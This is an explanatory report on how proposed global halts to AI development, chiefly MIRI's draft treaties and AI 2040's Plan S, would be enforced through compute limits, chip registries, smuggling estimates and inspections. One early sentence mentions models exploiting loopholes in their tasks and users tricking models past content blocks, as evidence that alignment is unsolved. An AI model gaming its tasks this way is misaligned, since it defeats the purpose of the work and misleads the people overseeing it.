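# How scenarios of a global halt to AI development depict its enforcement

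## What halt scenarios are and which ones describe enforcement

A halt scenario is a story, a draft treaty or a detailed account of how policy could unfold, based on the premise that the world has to stop building more capable AI. The aim is to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work. The halt, often called a "moratorium", covers every country. Governments enforce it by checking on companies and on each other, and by acting when they find somebody still building. The main examples appeared between March 2023 and July 2026, and most come from people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California.

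### The premise, and why it puts enforcement first

The premise rests on two claims. The first is that developers will not solve alignment (the problem of building AI systems whose goals reliably match what people want) before somebody builds superintelligence. The second is that a misaligned superintelligence would kill or permanently disempower everyone, whichever country it came from.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) supports the claim about alignment by noting that an automated training process sets the hundreds of billions to trillions of numerical weights in today's AI, and that engineers cannot read goals from those weights or write goals into them. Developers also still fail at much easier problems, such as stopping users from tricking models into producing blocked content and stopping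 models from exploiting loopholes in their tasks. Scher and colleagues admit that they do not fully defend the claim. They argue instead that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, since the nuclear industry already guards strictly against dangers hundreds of times less likely.

The wait could be long. In a 2023 essay that jacquesthibs excerpted in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023), the MIRI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky noted that AI research had taken more than 60 years to get where it was, and thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long.

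Many people reject this. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom thezvi quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, sees a wide divide between those who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and those, like him, who don't. A narrower disagreement matters more for enforcement. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios about advanced AI, shares the fear of losing control. But in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he called alignment probably solvable, given about a decade and a large workforce of trustworthy human-level AIs. People who agree with him will want a slowdown, while those who think current methods won't lead to a good outcome will want a halt that lasts for decades.

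The second claim makes the halt hard to police. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares its text with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. Observers generally credit that treaty with keeping the number of nuclear states low, although India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside it and North Korea did so after leaving. The nuclear order has survived those four failures, but under the draft a breakout to superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once". The draft therefore requires its parties to restrain themselves and to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to stop development in countries that never signed.

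Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone halted AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both halted without enforcing the halt on others, they estimate that the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

Kokotajlo adds a reason why a halt depends more on its inspectors than a slowdown does. In a slowdown, governments can set the pace of the open projects so that they stay ahead of a hidden one. In a halt, the open projects stop, so a hidden project gains on them however slowly it works.

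All this assumes that the defector can reach superintelligence with whatever it manages to hide or keep. If that takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, a small group with a few dozen is no threat to the halt, and inspectors can look for large, expensive equipment. If it takes a clever idea and a modest machine room, inspectors have almost nothing to look for. This is why halt scenarios focus on computing power.

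### Compute, FLOP and H100-equivalents

Compute is the computing power that AI runs on, and most of it comes from specialised chips. In training, developers use it to process large amounts of data and adjust a model's weights step by step. In inference, it is used to run the finished model, for instance to answer a question, without changing the weights. Scher and colleagues want to stop the training of more capable models but let people keep using existing ones. The same chips can do both jobs, so finding a chip does not show whether its owner is breaking the rules.

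FLOP, short for floating-point operations, measures the size of a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it uses, whereas a chip's speed is measured in operations per second. Under the model agreement by Scher and colleagues, states prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Smaller runs need neither. The upper limit is low enough to rule out training runs the size of those for two models that already existed in 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took roughly 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

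The If Anyone Builds It draft closes two loopholes in counting training operations. It defines training as any process that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning an existing model. It also counts operations in either a standard 16-bit number format or the format the developer used, whichever gives the higher total, so a developer cannot shrink the official size of a run by switching to less precise numbers.

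An H100-equivalent is a unit of AI chip speed equal to that of one Nvidia H100, which performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Both MIRI's model agreement and the book's draft treaty allow at most 16 unmonitored H100-equivalents in one place or network. That much hardware cost about $500,000 in 2025. The book itself gives 8 as a clearly safe limit.

The chip limit helps enforce the FLOP limits because a small cluster needs a long time to complete a large run. Sixteen H100s at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second. They would take two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or four years at a more realistic half speed. But at full speed they would reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the level at which a developer needs approval, in about a week. The cap therefore does a fair job of preventing prohibited runs but does little to prevent unapproved runs in the supervised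 range, where the authorities would have to rely on developers reporting themselves or on other evidence.

Developers keep finding better algorithms and data, so a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in a few years may be far more capable than one trained with the same amount now. This is why Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research. Those who drafted the book's treaty acknowledge a worse possibility, that somebody invents a kind of AI that needs few specialised chips, which might make enforcement substantially harder.

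### The halt texts in order of date

Yudkowsky's essay, which TIME published in March 2023, came first. He was responding to an open letter calling for a six-month pause, which he thought asked for far too little. In *An AI researcher who has been warning about the technology*, Bhaimiya reported that Yudkowsky wanted an "indefinite and worldwide" ban. The essay is an opinion piece that lists demands rather than telling a story: shut down the large clusters of chips, cap the compute that anyone may use for training and lower the cap as algorithms improve, grant no exceptions to governments or militaries, track every chip sold, and be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. Yudkowsky didn't give a figure for the cap or name a body to track the chips.

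Two years later MIRI's technical governance team began to fill this in. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) sketches four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. In "Light-Touch", they carry on much as they do now. In "US National Project", the United States races for unilateral control. In "Threat of Sabotage", rival states hold each other back by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Barnett and Scher favour the fourth, "Off Switch and Halt", in which countries first build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI development on demand (the off switch) and later use them to halt it, possibly for decades.

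Barnett and Scher's report is a research agenda with about 400 open questions, and it treats enforcement mostly through questions, such as which chips need watching once a halt begins and how governments can make sure that the chips they know about are not being used to break it. The report lists "difficult to implement" and "not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks of its preferred scenario. In an August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) proposed a treaty with an international body to monitor AI development, and acknowledged that inspectors would struggle to tell benign uses of chips from dangerous ones.

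In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding. An online supplement contains answers to readers' questions and the draft treaty, a legal text with notes and historical precedents after each article. The treaty's drafters say that they are not policymakers, that their numbers are guesses, and that they have left most of the annexes unwritten.

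Even so, it specifies who would act. A new International Superintelligence Agency has a 15-member Executive Council, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. A majority of the Council can approve a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a suspected site. In an emergency, the agency's director-general can change the FLOP limits at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Enforcers do not have to prove intent, because the parties assume that any developer that exceeds the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

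In November 2025, MIRI published its own model agreement, by Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta. It combines a short policy report with the agreement's full text, a commentary, a plan for introducing the agreement in stages and an appendix on locating existing chips.

The agreement and the book's treaty share a basic design: FLOP limits, the 16-chip cap, tracking and monitoring of chips, and restrictions on research. Both drafts pair treaty language with commentary and precedents from arms control. They differ in who is in charge. Scher and colleagues begin with an Executive Council of the United States and China, which can admit others later, and they want few parties to have a say over changes so that the rules can adapt quickly. They also give the two powers more room to check on each other with their own intelligence services. In the book's treaty, the Council has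 15 members with one vote each and can overrule the United States or China, which a council of two cannot do.

Both come from people at MIRI, so their agreement on most points shows that one group of researchers has settled on the design, but it is weak evidence that the design is sound.

The only halt text from outside that group is a side branch of *AI 2040*, a longer story that the AI Futures Project released in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) presented *AI 2040* as a prescription from the organization behind a dire 2025 forecast. The story starts in the present. AI becomes the main issue of the 2028 American presidential election, and the new president then chooses among five plans. Plan D continues the race, Plan C slows it by a few months while staying within the American lead over China, and Plan B adds sabotage of Chinese projects. Plan A is a negotiated slowdown. Plan S, "shut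 it all down", is the halt.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that in the short versions of Plans B, C and D, talks with China collapse only because the United States refuses to let China verify American compliance. A deal to slow or halt AI development therefore depends on the United States opening its data centres to China.

Plan S is less detailed than its place in the story suggests. One of the authors told commenters that the side branches received less detail than the main story and that this one trails off without a definite outcome. The authors consider a shutdown a serious option but do not recommend it, mainly because they expect it to break down eventually. Kokotajlo would reconsider if he became convinced that such deals could hold for decades. Soares leans toward a shutdown. He doubts that Plan A would work as written but, as quoted by thezvi, thinks it might produce evidence that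 persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S, "which I think has a shot".

### Two texts for comparison: Plan A and MAIM

Plan A, which takes up most of *AI 2040*, is not a halt scenario, because superintelligence still arrives, in 2040 rather than in 2030 as it does without a deal. The United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 and stop development for about six months while they set up verification. Development then resumes cautiously and stops again later in the 2030s, when the AIs approach the limit of what people can control. All research at the leading data centres is public. Each side can also destroy the other's new data centres if the deal fails, an arrangement that *AI 2040* calls mutually assured compute destruction.

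Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the story is a recommendation and that it assumes the government does what he and his colleagues advise. That leaves the signing of the deal unexplained, but they give its enforcement more attention than they give Plan S. They consider what happens if China cheats aggressively or if regulators approve a flawed safety case, and they have run about ten tabletop exercises in which players start from an informal US–China understanding and have to work out the rest. The story describes a slowdown, but it is a useful comparison for halts because much of the enforcement machinery is the same and the team has tried to make it fail.

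The other comparison comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which rival states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage, without needing a signed agreement. Barnett and Scher expect their similar "Threat of Sabotage" scenario to slow AI development, but they rate its risk of war as high and its stability as ambiguous.

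### Four questions about enforcement

A text's genre partly determines what it can show about enforcement. A draft treaty can assign duties and set limits article by article, but it doesn't depict a government cheating. A story can, though its writer decides whether the inspectors catch it. Four questions help distinguish writers who have worked out how enforcement would operate from those who have only called for it.

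- Do they say who does what? "Track all chips" is a demand. A named agency whose council can order an inspection by majority vote is at least a procedure.
- Do they give numbers, such as how many chips, how much training and how long a breach would take? A reader can test a limit of 16 chips with simple division, as above, but not a limit without a figure.
- Does an opponent try to evade the rule? A limit that nobody in the text resists may hold only because nobody resists it.
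- Do they show what follows when enforcement fails? By the premise, a single failure could be the last one, so an author who stops at the signing of the treaty has left out the case that matters most.

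## Counting the world's AI chips and controlling new ones

A limit of 16 chips works only if governments know who holds more than 16. Under the model agreement by Scher and colleagues, governments would have to find existing chips, move nearly all of them to monitored sites, and track every new chip from the factory to such a site. *AI 2040* describes a similar scheme for its slowdown and estimates that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. Smugglers have already moved hundreds of thousands of chips past American export controls, and both schemes can be tested against that record.

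### Which clusters the rules cover

Scher and colleagues apply their rules to any "covered chip cluster", a set of chips with more combined speed than 16 H100s or more than 1,280 gigabytes of combined memory, the total for 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if their machines can exchange data at more than 25 gigabits per second, or if somebody has linked them to work on the same job. Internet connections outside data centres are slower than that, so hobbyists should not form a cluster by accident. The memory limit targets people who deliberately split a large cluster into small ones and train a single model across all of them. Three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building would count as a covered cluster.

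The rules go by speed rather than the manufacturer's label, because there is no clear distinction between AI chips and other advanced chips. A warehouse full of gaming cards would also need monitoring if its owner could set them up for AI and they exceeded the limit.

The treaty from If Anyone Builds It has the same limit on speed and none on memory. Its drafters raised the book's limit from 8 to 16, and their only justification is that 16 is "likely still safe for some time yet". Going back to 8 would double the time any training run takes.

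The drafters prefer a limit of 16 chips in both drafts, partly because a lower one would be harder to police. They think a site with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that below 100 the search may become quite difficult. They expect even 16 to be a challenge, though they would let the technical staff cut the limit to 8 if necessary. Scher and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability threefold each year. Without an effective ban on research, the cluster size that inspectors need to watch for would shrink at the same rate, from 16 chips to fewer than two within two years.

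Smaller chip holdings stay outside the system unless their owners pool them, network them or rotate them between sites to dodge inspectors. States must make "reasonable efforts" to watch sales of more than one H100-equivalent. The drafters considered registering every chip of that size but decided against it because they expect few loose chips to remain once governments have catalogued the clusters.

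### Finding the chips that already exist

Scher and colleagues argue against controlling only new chips, which some people favor because production is growing so fast that new chips will soon outnumber old ones. They say the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, not on their share of the total. They also reject voluntary registration, since some owners would refuse and each power would assume the other was hiding chips.

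Scher and colleagues' agreement therefore gives each state 120 days to locate every covered cluster, list it and bring it into a declared site. The state must also send the agreement's technical body a register of the chips' location, type and number, their serial numbers where available, and the equipment that connects them. It must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anybody moves a chip. The technical body has to approve each move, while under the book's treaty the new agency only has to be given the chance to watch. Both texts count a broken chip as working until inspectors have certified its destruction, so that a state can't write off good chips as scrap.

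Owners would keep their chips. A large data centre could stay where it is, in private hands, with monitors installed. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a larger site and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do. States would not be allowed to spread their chips over more sites than inspectors can cover. The drafters suggest that an inspection team should be able to get from an international airport to any site within 12 hours. They also suggest that the US government could rely on its constitutional power to take private property for public purposes if it pays compensation.

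Consolidation also makes the chips easier to disable if a state breaks the deal. The book's treaty drafters cite Iran, which agreed under the 2015 nuclear deal to run its uranium centrifuges at only two sites, Natanz and Fordow. Israel and the United States struck both in June 2025. The example supports their point, but it also gives any government that fears an attack a reason to keep some chips off the register.

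Police and regulators in each country would search for chips at home, and the intelligence agencies of other members would check that they had searched honestly. The domestic authorities would start with compulsory declarations and compare them with several years of sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei and from server makers such as Dell, Supermicro and Lenovo. They would also interview the technicians who build data centres. They could buy chips outright, offer cheap electricity to owners who move theirs to a monitored site, and send officers to pose as buyers or sellers on the black market.

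Foreign agencies cannot run sting operations in another country without causing a dispute over sovereignty, so they rely more on satellites, electricity data, informants and spot checks of sales records. One H100 draws about 700 watts, roughly what an average American home uses, and a site with hundreds of thousands of them needs as much power as a small city. Aluminium smelters use comparable amounts, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every smelter to check that none has been turned into a data centre.

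Not all of these tools work at every cluster size. The drafters rate satellites as very useful for finding clusters of 10,000 chips or more, somewhat useful at 1,000 and no help at 100. In the domestic search for clusters of 16 chips, they rate only four methods as very useful: compulsory reporting and payments to owners, which rely on owners coming forward, and stings and monitoring of the black market, which are ordinary police work.

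Scher and colleagues set a deadline for each band of cluster sizes, starting with the largest. They also estimate how long the smallest cluster in each band would need for a forbidden training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, assuming that chips run at half their peak speed in an 8-bit number format.

| Clusters above this many H100-equivalents | Deadline for monitoring them | Time for a 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP run at that size |
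|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

The deadlines closely match the running times, so the authorities should reach a cluster at the bottom of each band before it could finish one forbidden run. Larger clusters in the same band could finish sooner. For example, a hidden cluster of 9,000 chips, just short of the Day 1 group, could by the same arithmetic finish a forbidden run in about 31 hours and seven by Day 10. Scher and colleagues partly cover this gap by asking states to start tracking clusters above 1,000 chips before the agreement takes effect.

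The timetable also conflicts with the treaty text. The treaty allows 120 days for locating and consolidating every covered cluster, but the appendix with the timetable gives the authorities two years for clusters of 16 to 100 chips. Owners are supposed to have declared everything by Day 100, so a state could file a register that looks complete on time. But if it took the full two years over the small clusters, it would be in breach for most of that period. Either deadline would be easy to change, but the mismatch suggests that nobody has yet checked the two parts of the plan against each other.

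Most of the world's AI chips would be easy to find. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, by the research institute Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI computing power. A government with access to those companies' records could count most of the chips within days. Scher and colleagues expect the authorities to register most chips quickly but most clusters slowly, since a few clusters hold most of the chips.

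### Following new chips from the factory

New chips are easier to control because so few companies can make them. Nvidia, which sells graphics processing units (GPUs) for AI, designs the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and most AI chips come from a TSMC process that probably only two or three plants can run. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) adds that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Scher and colleagues mention one caveat, which is that China has a growing supply chain of its own.

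Under the agreement, monitoring begins when a plant makes memory and processors. It continues through testing, packaging, assembly, sale and delivery until the chips are running in a declared site. If inspectors cannot monitor a plant, it has to stop making AI chips.

The drafters cite as a precedent the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which let American and Soviet inspectors watch the gates of former missile factories for thirteen years and weigh, or sometimes x-ray, vehicles large enough to hold a missile. A chip is far easier to carry out of a factory than a missile. The drafters admit that inspectors cannot easily tell from the outside what a chip does, although current AI chips have distinctive designs, with large memories and circuits built for multiplying matrices. They leave the monitoring methods to an annex that has not yet been written.

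The trade rules depend on the buyer and the product. Members may sell chips to each other, and the technical body tracks each sale and approves it unless there is a reason not to. Chip-making equipment is more sensitive because chips last only a few years, while a factory can supply a country for many. A state could join, build up a chip industry and then leave. Scher and colleagues therefore want the whole Executive Council to agree before even a member can buy such equipment.

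States outside the agreement would not normally get AI chips or equipment. They would also need permission to buy other advanced chips, meaning those made with a 28-nanometre or more advanced process, which include smartphone processors. They could still rent computing time in member states, where monitors can see how customers use the chips, though the drafters mention that members could ban this too.

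Scher and colleagues' treaty would let its Executive Council cap the number of AI chips made each year, a power that the book's treaty lacks. The cap would be set so that members could replace worn-out chips but not stockpile new ones for a sudden breakout. If governments found they could not track production or stop smuggling, Scher and colleagues would consider banning new AI chips altogether.

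The drafters acknowledge that Taiwan complicates this. Taiwan has not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the drafters propose something similar for chips. The chip arrangement would have to be stronger than the nuclear one, because the most important factories in the system are in Taiwan, which China, one of the Council's two founding members, claims as its territory.

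Koopmanschap and Barten, of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, think that a regime of this kind would be technically sufficient for new chips today. If tracking failed, governments could stop production at a handful of plants. They expect the controls to weaken if dangerous AI needs fewer or simpler chips, because a small number is easier to steal in transit and somebody might eventually build a secret factory. But a secret factory would still be easier to spot than the small computing sites it would supply, so they expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the controls on new ones.

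### AI 2040's version and the 98.5% estimate

The scheme in *AI 2040* has the same parts but a simpler chain of command. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the United States and China tell the few companies that design AI chips and the few factories that make them to supply only licensed customers. Both countries send auditors to the factories to check. Governments then find the existing chips and move them to licensed data centres, called whitesites, where each side can send inspectors and install monitoring equipment. The post's writer contributed to the scenario, but the AI Futures Project has not endorsed his account.

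He considers controlling new chips easy and finding old ones "only slightly harder". Most chips sit in data centres the size of small cities, which are hard to hide, and governments can trace the rest through the customer records of Nvidia, TSMC and others. He cites the scenario's estimate that this would locate 98.5% of existing chips, and refers readers to its supplement on covert projects for the details. He does not say how many chips each method would find or how the remaining 1.5% was estimated.

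Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have already tried something similar with public information. Epoch AI, looking only at large facilities, identified the sites that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. It traced 15.7 million chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them, but knowing the owner is not enough to tell which building the chips are in. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch attributed 1.1 million to China as a whole. The other 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

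To reach 98.5%, governments could miss only about 300,000 of the 20.2 million chips. Even if they found every chip whose owner is already known, they would still have to find 93% of the rest. They would have powers that Epoch AI lacks, including access to private sales records, the right to enter buildings, and intelligence agencies. An estimate above 90% is therefore plausible if both governments cooperate, but the last few percentage points depend on how often the paperwork gives a chip's actual location.

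### What smuggling shows about the records

The Astral Codex Ten post notes that something like the scenario's controls on new chips already exists, and that the deal would only tighten it. The United States put export controls on advanced chips in October 2022 and widened them a year later. In April 2025 it began requiring a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. It lifted that restriction in July 2025, after which China limited H20 imports. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) describes the controls as looser again on paper, with an uncertain effect on legal shipments.

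They estimate that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. That would be about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000.

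Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It added up the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It also estimated how many chips dealers sell in China's grey market. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000. The first assumes that reporters and prosecutors have noticed only about a quarter of the smuggling, a guess based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. The second requires guessing how many dealers there are and how much each one sells, because reporters have seen only some of them. The broad agreement between the methods is somewhat reassuring, but the range is wide because both rely on guesses.

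The individual cases matter more for the halt texts than the total does, because they show where records fail. In the largest, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company, which passed servers on to China. The sales records would have led to a real customer that no longer had most of the goods. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites. Prosecutors have not proved most of these allegations, and Epoch AI considers it possible that none of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China. In another reported deal, a broker's $120 million order for 2,400 chips was large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia staff, but Epoch AI still lists the chips as diverted.

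All the known diversions went through middlemen after the chips had left the factory, so auditors at TSMC would not have stopped them. This supports Scher and colleagues' decision to follow each chip until it is installed, and shows that *AI 2040*'s auditors would need to do the same with each delivery.

The Chinese market also casts doubt on the drafters' hope that few loose chips would remain after the clusters were registered. The *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors offering banned chips in 2024, many with dozens to sell each month. One vendor told a *New York Times* reporter that customers ordered 200 or 300 at a time. An order of that size is well above the limit of 16, but Scher and colleagues would not finish searching for holdings in that size range until Day 100, and a dealer could easily split the order.

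If chips reported their own location, the registry would depend less on paperwork. Scher and colleagues note that current chips lack the firmware for this, that owners could refuse to install an update, and that a determined state could probably defeat it. In May 2026, CNAS recommended location checks and stronger controls on high-bandwidth memory to keep scarce chips from unauthorised users. Governments that signed a halt soon would have to rely largely on invoices and inspections at first.

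### How many chips 1.5% is

Epoch AI estimates that Google has about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 25% of the world's total, which implies a world stock of about 20 million. The 98.5% estimate would therefore leave about 300,000 H100-equivalents unaccounted for, enough to pass the 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP limit within an hour if they could all work on one run.

Finding 98.5% of the world's AI chips would leave 1.5% missing, which is almost exactly the low end of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate and less than half of its median. If inspectors found every legally sold chip but no smuggled ones, they would fall short of 98.5% across nearly all of Epoch's range.

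The target is much harder to reach if it applies to China alone. The Astral Codex Ten post uses the figure for both the world's chips and China's, but for an American president, China's are the ones that matter. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates from Chinese companies' usage that the country has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, close to a separate supply-based count. Missing 1.5% of that would leave only 42,000 unaccounted for. The table shows what share of the smuggled chips inspectors would have to find to meet each target, assuming they found all the chips that weren't smuggled.

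| Smuggled H100-equivalents (Epoch AI) | Share of a world stock of 20 million | Share to find for 98.5% worldwide | Share to find for 98.5% in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 (low end) | 1.5% | None | 86% |
| 660,000 (median) | 3.3% | 55% | 94% |
| 1.6 million (high end) | 8% | 81% | 97% |

Finding 55% of the smuggled chips seems achievable. Finding 94% of them would take the active help of the Chinese government.

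Smuggled chips are not necessarily hidden, however. Many probably sit in the ordinary data centres of companies that wanted Nvidia hardware. Beijing could find most of these by ordering its firms to disclose them, and inspectors could then count them like any others. The United States now polices the trade alone, and the Chinese government has no reason to help. Under a deal, China would at least have promised to help, and American inspectors could visit Chinese sites.

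The difficulty returns if Beijing wants to hide chips. It could choose from several hundred thousand chips whose last entry in Nvidia's or Supermicro's records is a company in Singapore or Malaysia. *AI 2040* assumes that each side cheats as much as it can. On that assumption, China would naturally take its 1.5% from the smuggled chips, and a larger stock of them would allow it to hide more.

The number of hidden chips could fall or rise by 2029, when the United States and China reach their agreement in the story. AI chips last only a few years, so many of those smuggled in 2024 and 2025 will be worn out or outdated by then. But the world's stock will also have grown, and if it were ten times as large, 1.5% of it would be 3 million H100-equivalents. A percentage that looks reassuring in 2026 could therefore mean far more hidden chips in 2029, which is why Scher and colleagues object to measuring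 the danger by shares.

### What "How to Catch a GPU" leaves out

Koopmanschap and Barten compared the enforcement measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements, including Scher and colleagues' text. Seven include a registry of chip locations. Only two include measures to detect illegal trade in chips, though smuggling may account for a third of China's computing power. Only Scher and colleagues' agreement would gather chips into monitored sites.

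Their judgment that governments could track new chips covers only specialised AI chips. They leave consumer GPUs and ordinary processors for later research, including whether anyone could use them to break an agreement. Scher and colleagues' rules would reach some of that hardware, including the warehouse of gaming cards. Sales of those cards are much harder to trace, since shops sell them one at a time to people who leave no record with the manufacturer.

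They also assess only whether enforcement is technically possible, not the legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles. For existing chips, those obstacles may be most of the problem. Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China, so a Chinese company that bought smuggled H100s may have broken no law there. To declare them under the agreement, it would have to hand over serial numbers that American investigators could use to trace its suppliers. The payments and cheap electricity in Scher and colleagues' plan might persuade some owners to come forward anyway. Others would want an amnesty first, and the United States would have to offer it to buyers and brokers whose partners it is now prosecuting.

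## Checking what the chips are used for

Registered chips at a declared site can still be used to train a forbidden model. Inspectors outside the site would learn only a little from its power use, heat and network traffic. To find out what the chips are computing, they need evidence that the owners have good reasons to withhold. Training code is a trade secret, users expect their conversations to stay private, and some sites do military work. The United States and China would each want to inspect the other's data centres while revealing as little as possible about their own.

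### What the limits allow

Scher and colleagues limit the computing used to train a model, counted in FLOP, because it is relatively easy to define and measure. They would rather limit what the model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training. Their precedent for a numerical cap is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

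The limits of 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP apply to the initial training of a new model. Post-training, which adapts a model after its initial training, is limited to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Any further training of a model that predates the agreement also counts as post-training. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these, and no government could take them all back, so the agreement lets people use them and forbids only large modifications.

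| Size of the run in FLOP | Initial training of a new model | Post-training, or any training of an older model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> | Free | Free |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>23</sup> | Needs approval and monitoring | Needs approval and monitoring |
| 10<sup>23</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | Needs approval and monitoring | Banned |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Banned | Banned |

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues describe as near the state of the art in August 2025, was trained with about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, three times the limit for a new model. Models trained with 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP have so far appeared harmless.

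These comparisons go out of date quickly. If the training compute needed for a given capability kept falling threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues estimate, a permitted run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would match DeepSeek-V3 after one year. After a little over four years, a run of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, which needs no approval, would achieve what had taken 10<sup>24</sup>. The limits therefore remain effective only if the ban on research holds or the agreement's officials keep lowering them.

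The technical body that runs the agreement can also make exceptions for safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its director-general considers safe. An exempt run may exceed 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP if supervised. Scher and colleagues do not define "safe" further. Either the United States or China can veto an exemption.

### What inspectors would see

A developer planning a run in the monitored range would have to give the technical body all its training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. They would check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. Once training began, the developer could make only small changes that the technical body had cleared in advance. The technical body could ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a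 pause if it showed worrying abilities.

This gives the two powers great control over everyone else. A French hospital group training a medical model of this size would need the signatures of an American and a Chinese official, unless the model was exempt. The article sets no deadline for their answer, so either official could hold up the project by waiting.

Developers would also have to expose their methods to a rival. The agreement bars inspectors from removing data or storage devices and requires a log of who has looked at what, but inspectors could still remember code they had read. That knowledge would be less useful during a halt, when nobody could lawfully use it to train a larger model, but it would regain its value as soon as the agreement collapsed.

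Most chips would be running existing models rather than training new ones, and inspectors would have to watch these too. Scher and colleagues want continuous checks on the total use of every declared cluster. The checks would begin with inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare what their chips were doing, and the technical body would rerun some of the declared work to see whether it got the same result. Later, the chips could report on their work and let the Council switch them off remotely.

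Physical inspections have precedents in nuclear oversight. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and over 23,000 seals at nuclear sites, and the American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial power plant. Cameras and seals can show that nobody has moved a chip, but not what it is computing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think physical inspections could begin immediately, mainly to check that declared chips stay in place. They stress that such access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet.

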